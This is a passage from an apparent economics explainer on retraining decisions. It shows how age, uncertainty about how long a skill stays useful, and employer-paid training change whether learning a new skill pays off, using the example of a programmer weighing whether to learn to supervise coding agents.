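A 60-year-old loses money by learning a skill that would pay off well for a 35-year-old. This fits the sharp change at about 55 in the German data, although Battisti and colleagues add that older people may also find new skills harder to learn. If the skill stays useful for only five years, the 35-year-old loses the same amount as the 60-year-old. Rapid technological change can therefore discourage young workers from retraining, as approaching retirement discourages older ones, because both shorten the time in which training can pay off.

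The decision is harder when workers don't know how long a new skill will last. If the 35-year-old thinks the skill is equally likely to last 30 years or three, the average net gain is $41,000, but there is an even chance of losing $13,000. Someone who has just lost a job may be unable to take that risk or to borrow the money. A programmer deciding in 2026 whether to learn to supervise coding agents has little basis for guessing how long that skill will be scarce.

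Training during paid working hours removes most of this risk for the worker. With no fees or lost wages, even a skill that stays useful for only three years is worth learning at 60. But the employer then has to work out whether the training will pay for itself, allowing for the chance that the worker will leave before it does.
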